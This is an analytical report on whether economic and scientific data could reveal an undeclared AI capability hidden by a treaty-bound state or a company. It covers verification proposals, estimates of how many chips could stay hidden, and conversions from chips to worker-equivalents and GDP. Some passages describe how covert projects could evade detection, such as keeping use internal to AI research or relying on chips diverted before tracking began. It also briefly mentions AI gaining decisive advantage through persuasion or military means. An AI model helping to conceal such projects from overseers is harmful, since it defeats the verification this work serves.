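# Economic and innovation anomalies as evidence of an undeclared AI capability

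## Why a hidden AI might show in economic and scientific data

An undeclared AI capability is an AI system, or a level of AI ability, that its owner hides from treaty partners, regulators or the public. The owner might be a government that has promised to keep its AI below some limit, or a company that reserves its best model for its own staff. Either can keep the model secret and still have trouble hiding its effects. If engineers use the model to design chips, better chips may reach the market. If factories run better because of it, national output may grow faster than the country's workers and machines can account for. A trace is any observable effect of using a hidden AI. Governments, journals and companies already publish much of the data where traces would appear, such as figures on output, exports, patents, scientific papers and drug approvals. An analyst could in principle notice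 an odd movement in these data and infer that a hidden AI caused it.

People who design checks on AI agreements have mentioned this idea but done little with it. They reasonably prefer to look for the project itself, because a building full of chips is much better evidence than a year of strong exports. Economic and scientific data matter when that search fails.

### What a treaty would limit, and how a party could slip past it

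The United States and China, where most frontier AI development happens, have so far agreed mainly to talk. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that a September 2026 summit in Washington produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November, but no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some of the pressure for firmer measures comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

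*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of a binding limit on AI development. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model of 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen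 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Inspectors enforcing limits like these would mostly track hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories. To find hidden computing capacity, the proposals rely on satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring, geophysical sensors, signals intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and records of where AI researchers work. No category covers what the hidden capacity might produce. The closest measure is financial intelligence, but the paper lists it among the ways to stop chips from reaching unmonitored sites, so it tracks spending on the hardware.

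These methods can miss a project. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The limit in the draft treaty is about 600 times smaller. The treaty would therefore rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards, which would miss any chips hidden before tracking began.

Human sources are the other main means of detection, and their number may shrink. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors whom developers had publicly listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Each is a possible whistleblower. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs, and a violator can pick a small, well-vetted team.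 Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in policing a ban on AI research, and says the challenge grows once AI can do the research, because a violator then needs only computing power.

One of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's paper uses almost the same reasoning as a search for economic anomalies. Outside evaluators would test AI models for capability gains that the permitted amounts of computing and research cannot explain. An unexplained gain would suggest forbidden progress, though Scher treats it only as a reason to investigate further. The evaluators need access to the model, so the method fails when development is entirely secret, but outsiders can still look at what the model has done.

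### What the verification literature says about economic traces

Two works on verification address that possibility directly. One is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which lists "General intelligence gathering (economic)" among its many verification methods. Its one-sentence description says that public discussion of how a country is integrating AI, scientific studies, general economic measures and private financial data are all likely to show when the country is "getting substantial economic returns from its AI systems and automation". Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as high and estimate that it would take one to two years to prepare. They also note that verifiers checking rules on the use of AI models could benefit from monitoring downstream effects such as economic growth.

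The high rating is a rough judgement about whether governments could put the method into practice. Scher and Thiergart give no figure for how often it would catch a violator or accuse an innocent country. Gathering economic data is plainly feasible, since governments already do it. But the sentence concerns a country that earns a lot from AI, and a country could do that using only declared models. To infer that it had an undeclared AI, an analyst would have to know how much the declared models could have earned, and Scher and Thiergart do not discuss how to work that out.

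Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They describe six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could establish compliance on its own if fully built. They also list 15 supplementary mechanisms, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. Economic traces come up under one of these, open-source intelligence, which is the study of public information such as news reports and social media posts. They write that such information could reveal forbidden deployment of AI through its economic, scientific or military impacts.

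They add three reservations, partly in a footnote. The impacts might become evident only after the deployment has caused harm or given the violator an unfair advantage, both of which the treaty is meant to prevent. A violator could also delay the wider impacts by using the AI inside one organisation, for example to do AI research. And even when an advance becomes visible, it may be hard to establish quickly whether it came from ordinary progress, AI that complies with the rules or AI that breaks them.

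That last reservation seems the most serious, because it would hold even if the data were prompt and perfect. If a country's chemical industry suddenly improved, the cause might be a good idea from its chemists, good use of a permitted model, or use of a banned one, and the economic figures would look much the same in each case.

Neither work specifies how large a gain would have to be before anyone could notice it, how long noticing would take or how often the suspicion would be wrong. Later work has not filled the gap. Economic traces are absent from Scher's 28 mechanisms, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not list them among the ways to find hidden capacity, although the eight proposals they sorted include both the catalogue and the six-layer scheme. They were asking how to find chips, however, and a growth figure does not show where chips are. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih,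 Song and colleagues (2026) ask how governance goals can become concrete claims that one side makes and the other checks, but the owner of a secret project makes no claim about it.

### A state under a treaty and a company with a better model than it sells

The two kinds of hidden owner would leave different traces, and different people would be looking for them.

Rival governments watch a state that cheats on a treaty, and their intelligence services can follow up a suspicion. The state can also use the AI across its whole economy. RAND, an American research organisation, has described how this could lead to a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI capability, real-world deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up. A state that cheats to gain this kind of advantage has to deploy the AI widely, and wide deployment is the use most likely to show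 in national statistics. A state that wants the AI for code-breaking or weapons design doesn't need to deploy it widely, so its economy could look ordinary for years despite a serious treaty violation.

A company that keeps a model private usually breaks no treaty and often no law. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, estimates that the top AI companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public models early that year. Every top company has such models because engineers need weeks to make a new model cheap and safe enough to sell. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The voluntary testing scheme that the US government set up in June 2026 applies to models that a developer plans to release outside the company, but it is unclear whether it also covers models still under development.

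Other rules cover slightly more of what developers do internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used. Neither specifies what developers must reveal about internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that a working internal system could escape the rules altogether.

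The gap between internal and public models could widen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. Those who doubted that the secrecy would last cited leaks, a culture of boasting and the pressure to earn money from the models.

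A company's hidden AI is harder for an outside economist to detect. Its undisclosed models work mainly on AI research and engineering, so the gains first go into code and the next model, as Baker and colleagues' footnote anticipates. Those gains can be very large without being visible from outside. The America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's report of a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Both figures are public because Anthropic chose to publish them. National statistics offices do not separately record code that a firm writes for itself and does not sell. A two-month lead is also shorter than the quarter that a typical growth figure covers, so a statistician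 could hardly separate the hidden model's effect from that of the public model that soon follows. A company would have to hold back a much better model for much longer before it made sense to look for its effects in economic data.

### From capability to inference

People naturally expect a very strong AI to show up in the economy, partly because they define strong AI in economic terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", a definition quoted in a survey by the AI evaluation group METR. Other definitions rest on the money an AI earns. But such an AI would not affect the statistics until somebody gave it work to do, and more would have to happen before an analyst suspected it existed.

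The chain from a hidden AI to evidence of it has five links. Capability is what the AI can do. Use is what its owner has it do, limited by the chips available and the number of people the owner trusts to know. Output is the goods, discoveries or savings that result. The published record is what statistics offices, customs agencies, patent offices and journals eventually publish. Inference is the analyst's judgement about what caused the pattern in that record.

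Suppose a state has a secret model that is extremely good at chemistry. Only three government laboratories know about it, so most of its ability goes unused. They use it to develop one good catalyst, which lets one refitted plant make 10% more plastic from the same raw material. The national accounts combine that plant's output with that of several hundred others, so the industry total, published months later, rises only slightly. An analyst abroad who notices the rise also has to consider cheaper gas, stronger foreign demand and a new plant that opened the same year. The data therefore give the analyst almost no evidence of the model, even though its capability is real and hiding it is a serious violation.

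At the third and fourth links the usual measures are gross domestic product and two kinds of productivity. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and economists compute it by subtraction:

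total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

If output grows by 4% in a year and hours worked do not change, labour productivity rises by 4%. If the stock of machines, buildings and other capital grows by 6% that year, and capital earns a third of national income, economists attribute 2 percentage points of the output growth to capital (a third of 6%). The remaining 2 points are total factor productivity growth.

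A hidden AI's work would tend to show up in total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labor and capital don't explain. Employer surveys don't count the AI's hours, and if its chips are secret too, they are missing from the capital figures. Total factor productivity is therefore the obvious series to watch, but it is weak evidence because it also reflects data errors and anything else statisticians fail to measure, such as better management and unusually busy factories.

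An anomaly is a movement in an economic or scientific series that is larger than expected from the series' past behaviour and known causes. An analyst who overlooks an ordinary cause will therefore see an anomaly where there is none. A false alarm is an anomaly that someone takes as a sign of hidden AI when it has another cause. In the example above, an analyst who didn't know about the new plant might suspect that the state had a secret AI chemist. The suspicion would be correct, but the plant would have raised it even if the state had no such model.

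## How large a trace a hidden AI could leave

The size of a trace depends first on how many chips the owner can hide, because chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once. The next steps are to estimate how many AI agents those chips can run, how much human work the agents can do and what that work is worth. Each step adds uncertainty, and the estimate of human work adds the most.

### How many chips could stay hidden

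The most detailed estimate for a state under a treaty comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, a competent effort would gain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. In the branch of the scenario that contains a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues think other methods would very probably find a project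 of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a hidden cluster could be by counting chips with no known owner. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company. Another 1.12 million belong to China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous because the missing chips need not all belong to one owner. They cannot rule out a single site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner actively conceals it.

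People have already smuggled chips on this scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Most of these chips may do ordinary work, so the estimate is little evidence of secret AI, but it does make 500,000 hidden chips seem a reasonable number to use from here on.

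### From chips to worker-equivalents

A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI running time that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many worker-equivalents OpenAI could run using GPT-5. OpenAI then had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models rather than training them. Such chips typically achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so these could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and took a median of 19 trillion.

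Converting tokens into people is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers, but this assumes that a model's token achieves as much as a person's. Epoch AI therefore also made an estimate from METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

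That is about 15 worker-equivalents per H100-equivalent, with an interval from less than one to more than 600. An older method, which divides computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers for the same hardware, or one for every five chips.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, updated the estimate a year later for the whole industry. They projected how many AI chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027 given the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production. They converted the total to Nvidia GB300s, a newer chip than the H100, and multiplied by the number of agents each could run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's collection *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the best models. An agent that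 never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so Li and Bye equate this with the hours of 140 million to 700 million employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

The number of agents that hidden chips could run depends heavily on the chips' age. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 could run 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once, while an H200, a later version of the H100, could run 1.4. Nvidia says the test replays recorded coding sessions and requires the system to answer at a set speed. If Li and Bye used the GB300 figure, their 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million chips. Their estimate for the best models is then one to five agents per GB300, which would work as many hours as 4 to 22 full-time employees. An H200 running the cheaper DeepSeek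 V4 Pro would work as many hours as about six.

A rate of 15 is therefore reasonable, though the evidence seems to justify only a range of one to a few dozen. The hidden owner would also tend to fall behind over time. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and an owner who diverted chips before a treaty took effect can't easily replace them. More efficient software would still help, because it can run on old hardware.

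### From worker-equivalents to GDP

Suppose each worker-equivalent adds $50,000 a year to national output. One million of them add $50 billion, which is 0.25% of a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's. Ten million add $500 billion, or 2.5%. At 15 worker-equivalents per chip, one million need about 67,000 H100-equivalents and ten million need about 670,000.

The $50,000 is a guess, but market prices provide a loose check. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the chips in their projection earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of their 140 million to 700 million worker-equivalents is 28 million to 140 million, so revenue per worker-equivalent would be between $19,000 and $190,000, depending on how the two ranges are paired. Prices will probably fall, though. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI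 performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and buyers rarely pay much for work that has become abundant. But a hidden model that is much better than public ones might do work worth several times more than $50,000 per worker-equivalent, and the results would scale in proportion.

These gains raise the level of output once. If the owner goes from no hidden AI to a million worker-equivalents, the economy becomes 0.25% larger and stays that much larger. Growth is higher only while the agents are starting work, then returns to its old rate even though they are still working. If the increase is spread over two years, it adds about 0.13 percentage points to annual growth; over three years, it adds about 0.08. For ten million worker-equivalents, the figures are 1.25 and 0.83 points.

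The table applies the same arithmetic to the estimates of hidden chips, using 15 worker-equivalents per chip, $50,000 each and a $20 trillion economy.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Worker-equivalents | Added output per year | Rise in GDP | Extra annual growth over two years | Extra annual growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150,000 | $7.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |
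| 100,000 | 1.5 million | $75 billion | 0.4% | 0.19 points | 0.13 points |
| 500,000 | 7.5 million | $375 billion | 1.9% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.5 million | 22.5 million | $1.1 trillion | 5.6% | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |

The large effects in the bottom rows depend on the owner using every hidden chip in the ordinary economy, which would mean letting thousands of firms use a secret model. The rows also leave out the AI that everyone else runs openly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the covert project's 500,000 H100-equivalents make up 0.25% of the world's total. If the other chips did comparable work, declared AI would add about 400 times as much output as hidden AI, and an analyst would need a very exact estimate of declared AI's contribution to detect the hidden part.

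National statistics are not exact enough to reliably show the yearly effect of a million hidden workers. Epoch AI estimates that US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than the official figures because statisticians miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. That estimated error is larger than the workers' effect, even though Nvidia is one of the most closely studied companies in the world.

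### Why the real gain could be smaller

The calculation assumes that every agent has useful work to do, which becomes less plausible as the number of agents grows. Most products need many kinds of work, and an AI that does some of them very well still has to wait for the rest. If desk engineering accounts for 20% of the cost of a railway, AI engineers working for free would cut the cost by at most 20%. Ten times as many would save no more, because people still have to buy the land, dig the tunnels and lay the track.

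Economists have a standard way of adding up such gains. In 1978 Charles Hulten showed that, in an efficient economy and for small changes, an industry's improvement counts in proportion to its sales:

growth in national total factor productivity = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth in that industry's total factor productivity)

If a hidden AI makes a chemical industry 10% more productive, and the industry's sales equal 5% of GDP, national productivity rises by 0.5%. If the plastics plant with the secret catalyst has sales of $2 billion in a $20 trillion economy, or 0.01% of GDP, a 10% gain there raises national productivity by only 0.001%.

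Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best when gains are small. When gains are large and other industries cannot use much more of the improved product, its price falls, its share of the economy shrinks, and each further improvement adds less to total output. Hidden agents could reach this point quickly. A million AI programmers would find plenty of valuable software to write, but if there were twenty million, the last million might be fixing bugs that don't bother anyone. Li and Bye acknowledge the same uncertainty about declared AI, asking whether demand will grow fast enough or whether the new chips will produce a glut of agents.

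Mainstream forecasts of AI's effect on growth often multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI could take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could profitably take over just under 5% of tasks within ten years, with an average saving of about 15%, which would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over the whole decade. The method still seems sound, but his share of tasks reflected the AI of that time, and agents can now do many more. With 20% of tasks and savings of 30%, the same method would give a rise of 6%.

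### Why it could be larger

An owner who understands bottlenecks would concentrate the agents, most obviously in research, because an idea costs no more to use in a thousand factories than in one and because research employs few people. The United States has roughly one and a half million researchers, so one million worker-equivalents capable of research would come close to matching them in number. The ratio of agents to people would be even higher in AI research. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories at about 10,000, and puts OpenAI alone at 7 million worker-equivalents.

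The gain would last longer if the hidden agents did research. Suppose that research normally adds one percentage point to a country's annual growth and that a million hidden agents double the research effort. If discoveries rose in proportion, growth would be a point higher for as long as the agents kept working. After five years the economy would be about 5% larger, compared with 0.25% in the first calculation, where the same number of agents did ordinary work.

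Discoveries probably would not rise in proportion to research effort. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Progress therefore depends on how well people can divide a problem, coordinate the parts and put them back together. If discoveries rose only with the square root of effort, doubling the effort would add about 0.4 points a year. Discoveries also get harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the example of Moore's law, under which chips improved steadily for decades only because the industry devoted more and more researchers to them. A new drug or alloy must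 also be tested and manufactured before it affects GDP.

AI research could escape some of these limits because its results can improve the AI agents doing the research. If hidden agents found ways each year to run twice as many agents on each chip, 7.5 million worker-equivalents would become 60 million in three years with no new chips. Some forecasts go much further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 by members of the AI Futures Project, projected that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

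The group is less worried about a small hidden project, because AI research also takes computing power. In its 2026 scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, 200 times the covert project's total. New algorithms can leak to the project but chips cannot, so the group wants governments to limit algorithmic progress more tightly than computing power. If the group is right, a covert project would gain ground slowly even with very good agents.

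### Explosive growth or more of the same

People disagree about hidden AI partly because they disagree about AI in general. Those who expect explosive growth start from the fact that labour limits output. A country can double its AI chips each year but not its population, so if AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does now, and so could the economy. Epoch AI set out this argument alongside its 2025 estimate, but noted that 7 million digital workers were far too few to cause such growth. Li and Bye's figures for 2027 are much closer to the scale needed.

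Most economists expect economic growth to stay near its past rate, about 3% a year worldwide. Electricity and computers changed almost every job without permanently lifting growth above its trend, and these economists expect bottlenecks to limit AI's effect in the same way. As long as a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks will take up a growing share of spending and limit how fast the economy can grow. The bottleneck argument becomes much weaker if robots eventually do the physical work too, such as digging tunnels and building chip factories.

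Economists and AI forecasters disagree less about the growth a hidden AI could cause than about the growth from openly deployed AI. Explosive growth requires an economy to invest its gains in more chips, which then do more work and pay for still more chips. The owner of a secret project cannot do that on a large scale without buying or building hardware that inspectors are looking for. Even someone who expects openly deployed AI to double the economy in a few years should therefore expect a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips to produce mostly a one-time rise in output. The two groups still disagree about how much further growth could come from AI improving its own software.

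### Whether GDP would move in time

Before AI agents existed, AI researchers had a related debate about whether economic growth would give warning of very powerful AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that it would, because AI slightly worse than transformative would come first and would already be so valuable that people would use it widely. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss.

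Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* scenarios, replied in 2020 that GDP is a poor measure of how close the danger is. He argued that the important point is when people can no longer change the outcome, and that AI might reach it through research, persuasion or military advantage while the economy still looked normal. GDP could miss this because new technology takes years to spread through firms, and a capability can decide a conflict without being sold.

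It is too early to judge either of their predictions fully, but the evidence so far supports part of each. Christiano was right that weaker systems would become valuable first. Li and Bye report that the leading developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold a year. But world output is far from doubling in four years, and AI has moved much faster in research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% to 25% between April and August 2026. Spending on hardware is one of the clearest signs of AI in GDP. Investment in data centres and related equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. AI's effect on productivity remains disputed.

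Christiano's argument also assumes that competing companies will sell each generation of AI as soon as it is useful. An owner who hides a model gives up those sales, so even if Christiano was right about open development, a hidden AI might not produce the economic warning he expected.

### Why AI research may leave no trace at all

The largest stock in the table, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could leave GDP unchanged if its owner used every chip for AI research, because the results, like a company's private models, would not be sold. Statistics offices generally value software that organisations write for their own use at what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. If a hidden model lets 500 engineers write ten times as much code for the same pay, the recorded value of the software stays the same. The accounts treat a state laboratory's research in much the same way.

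This is also the use that a secret owner has the most reason to choose. It needs few people and no customers, and a better model makes every later use more valuable. The project would begin to show in economic data only when the owner used the improved model for something else, such as drugs, chips or factories. By then the hidden model might be several generations ahead of the one the first diverted chips could run.

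## What openly used AI has done to the productivity figures

Publicly available AI offers a test of whether economic statistics can detect AI at all. Analysts know when the main products came out, roughly which industries use them and how much their developers earn. Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the share of businesses using AI at 17% in December 2025. Analysts looking for a hidden AI would have less information. Economists still disagree about whether public AI has raised national productivity, and several careful studies have found little effect so far.

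### The rise in productivity since 2022

American labour productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did before the pandemic. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis by the economist Philip Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts growth at 2.4% a year, compared with 1.3% from 2013 to 2019. Some forecasters already expect AI to keep productivity growing. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its baseline forecast for the first time.

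Luck thinks another explanation fits better. Output per hour also rises when companies produce the same amount in fewer hours. He found that output has grown about as fast as it did before the pandemic, while labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. During 2020 and 2021 many companies kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover, a practice economists call labour hoarding. When those companies later let the extra workers go, productivity would have risen without any new technology. In the internet boom of the 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up.

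The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, shows even less sign of new technology. It rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' official release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), reports a rise of 0.8% in 2025 and slower growth in each of the last two years. Neither figure rules out an effect from AI, because total factor productivity excludes gains that come from giving workers more equipment, such as data centres.

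The best-known case for an AI effect comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University. Carrigan (2026), in *The AI-productivity pay off is here and it’s slightly terrifying*, quotes his February article in the Financial Times. A revision had just cut US payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP growth still looked strong, at 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Producing that output with fewer workers implies higher productivity, which Brynjolfsson estimated rose by about 2.7% in 2025. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson sees the US entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI starts to pay off.

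Official figures soon weakened his case. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, puts fourth-quarter growth at only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. It adds that output growth and employment growth have differed by at least two points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports an official estimate of 2.1% productivity growth for 2025.

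Brynjolfsson was right that the job revisions would raise measured productivity. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked but left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. But the revised job figures could be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) notes that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that statisticians use to correct the totals. If the number of workers missing from those records has grown, part of the productivity gain is an error.

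The most recent figures could support either side. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the annualised rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 5 November. The second-quarter rate in the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) was 1.4%, so growth seemed to have more than doubled. But the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* compares the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. On that basis growth fell from 2.2% to 2.1%, partly because an even stronger quarter, at an annualised 5.2%, had dropped out of the comparison.

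### Whether industries that use AI improved more

Economists can't separate the effects of AI from those of labour hoarding in national figures, so they compare industries. Luck used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had the sharpest slowdown in hours after 2022 or the biggest acceleration in productivity up to 2024. Labour hoarding predicted the slowdown in hours, even when he included it in the same regression as each AI measure. This result links hoarding to hours, not directly to productivity, but slower growth in hours produced the productivity rise in his national figures.

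Luck says only that his results rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. They provide little evidence about the much more capable AI agents companies have used since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has now published figures for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so researchers can extend the test by a year.

The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, found that from late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity tended to grow about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms reporting AI use was ten points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the national speed-up in productivity growth since the 2010s. Manufacturing, for example, contributed more than the information sector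 despite using less AI.

One likely reason for the contrast is that the 19% figure doesn't account for how fast each industry was growing before. Information and professional services use a lot of AI, but they were already among the largest contributors to productivity growth in the 2010s. An analyst who looked only at recent growth could credit AI with an advantage these industries already had.

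In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson compared each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. Sectors that used more AI improved more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail had improved a great deal with little AI, and leaving it out more than doubled the correlation. Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient sector is poor statistical practice. Because the result depends so much on one sector, this method doesn't yet provide much evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

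He also notes that the speed-up began when AI investment was still small, so AI was probably not its only initial cause. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly think that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier causes.

Software publishing may be the clearest exception. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (August 2026) reported that the industry's productivity rose by 12.9% in 2025, after 4.0% in 2024. AI agents are most useful for coding, so a gain there is plausible. But the figure was also the highest among about 30 service industries, and some industry will have the highest figure every year. It looks like evidence of AI mainly because we already know that programmers use it.

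### What the accounts leave out

Some of the missing effect may be real output that statisticians don't count. One example is the gap in GDP growth that the previous section used as a yardstick, and Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains how it arises. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors to make them and sells them to foreign server makers while the chips are still abroad. If Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, it has added $30,000 of value. When an American data centre then buys the chip inside a server for $50,000, statisticians add $50,000 to GDP as investment and subtract $50,000 as an import. They should also add a $30,000 export, but they record none because no goods left the country and no foreign buyer paid for a licence, so the chip adds nothing to measured GDP.

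The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, told Epoch AI that customs documents do not contain the information needed to record such sales. Taiwan, where contractors make most of the chips, correctly leaves Nvidia's profit out of its own GDP, so no country's GDP includes it. Epoch AI projects that the gap will widen from 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to almost two by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing at their recent pace. Correcting it would also raise measured productivity growth, because it would add output without adding hours. Epoch AI could estimate the gap only because Nvidia publishes its income, and the owner of a secret project would publish nothing comparable.

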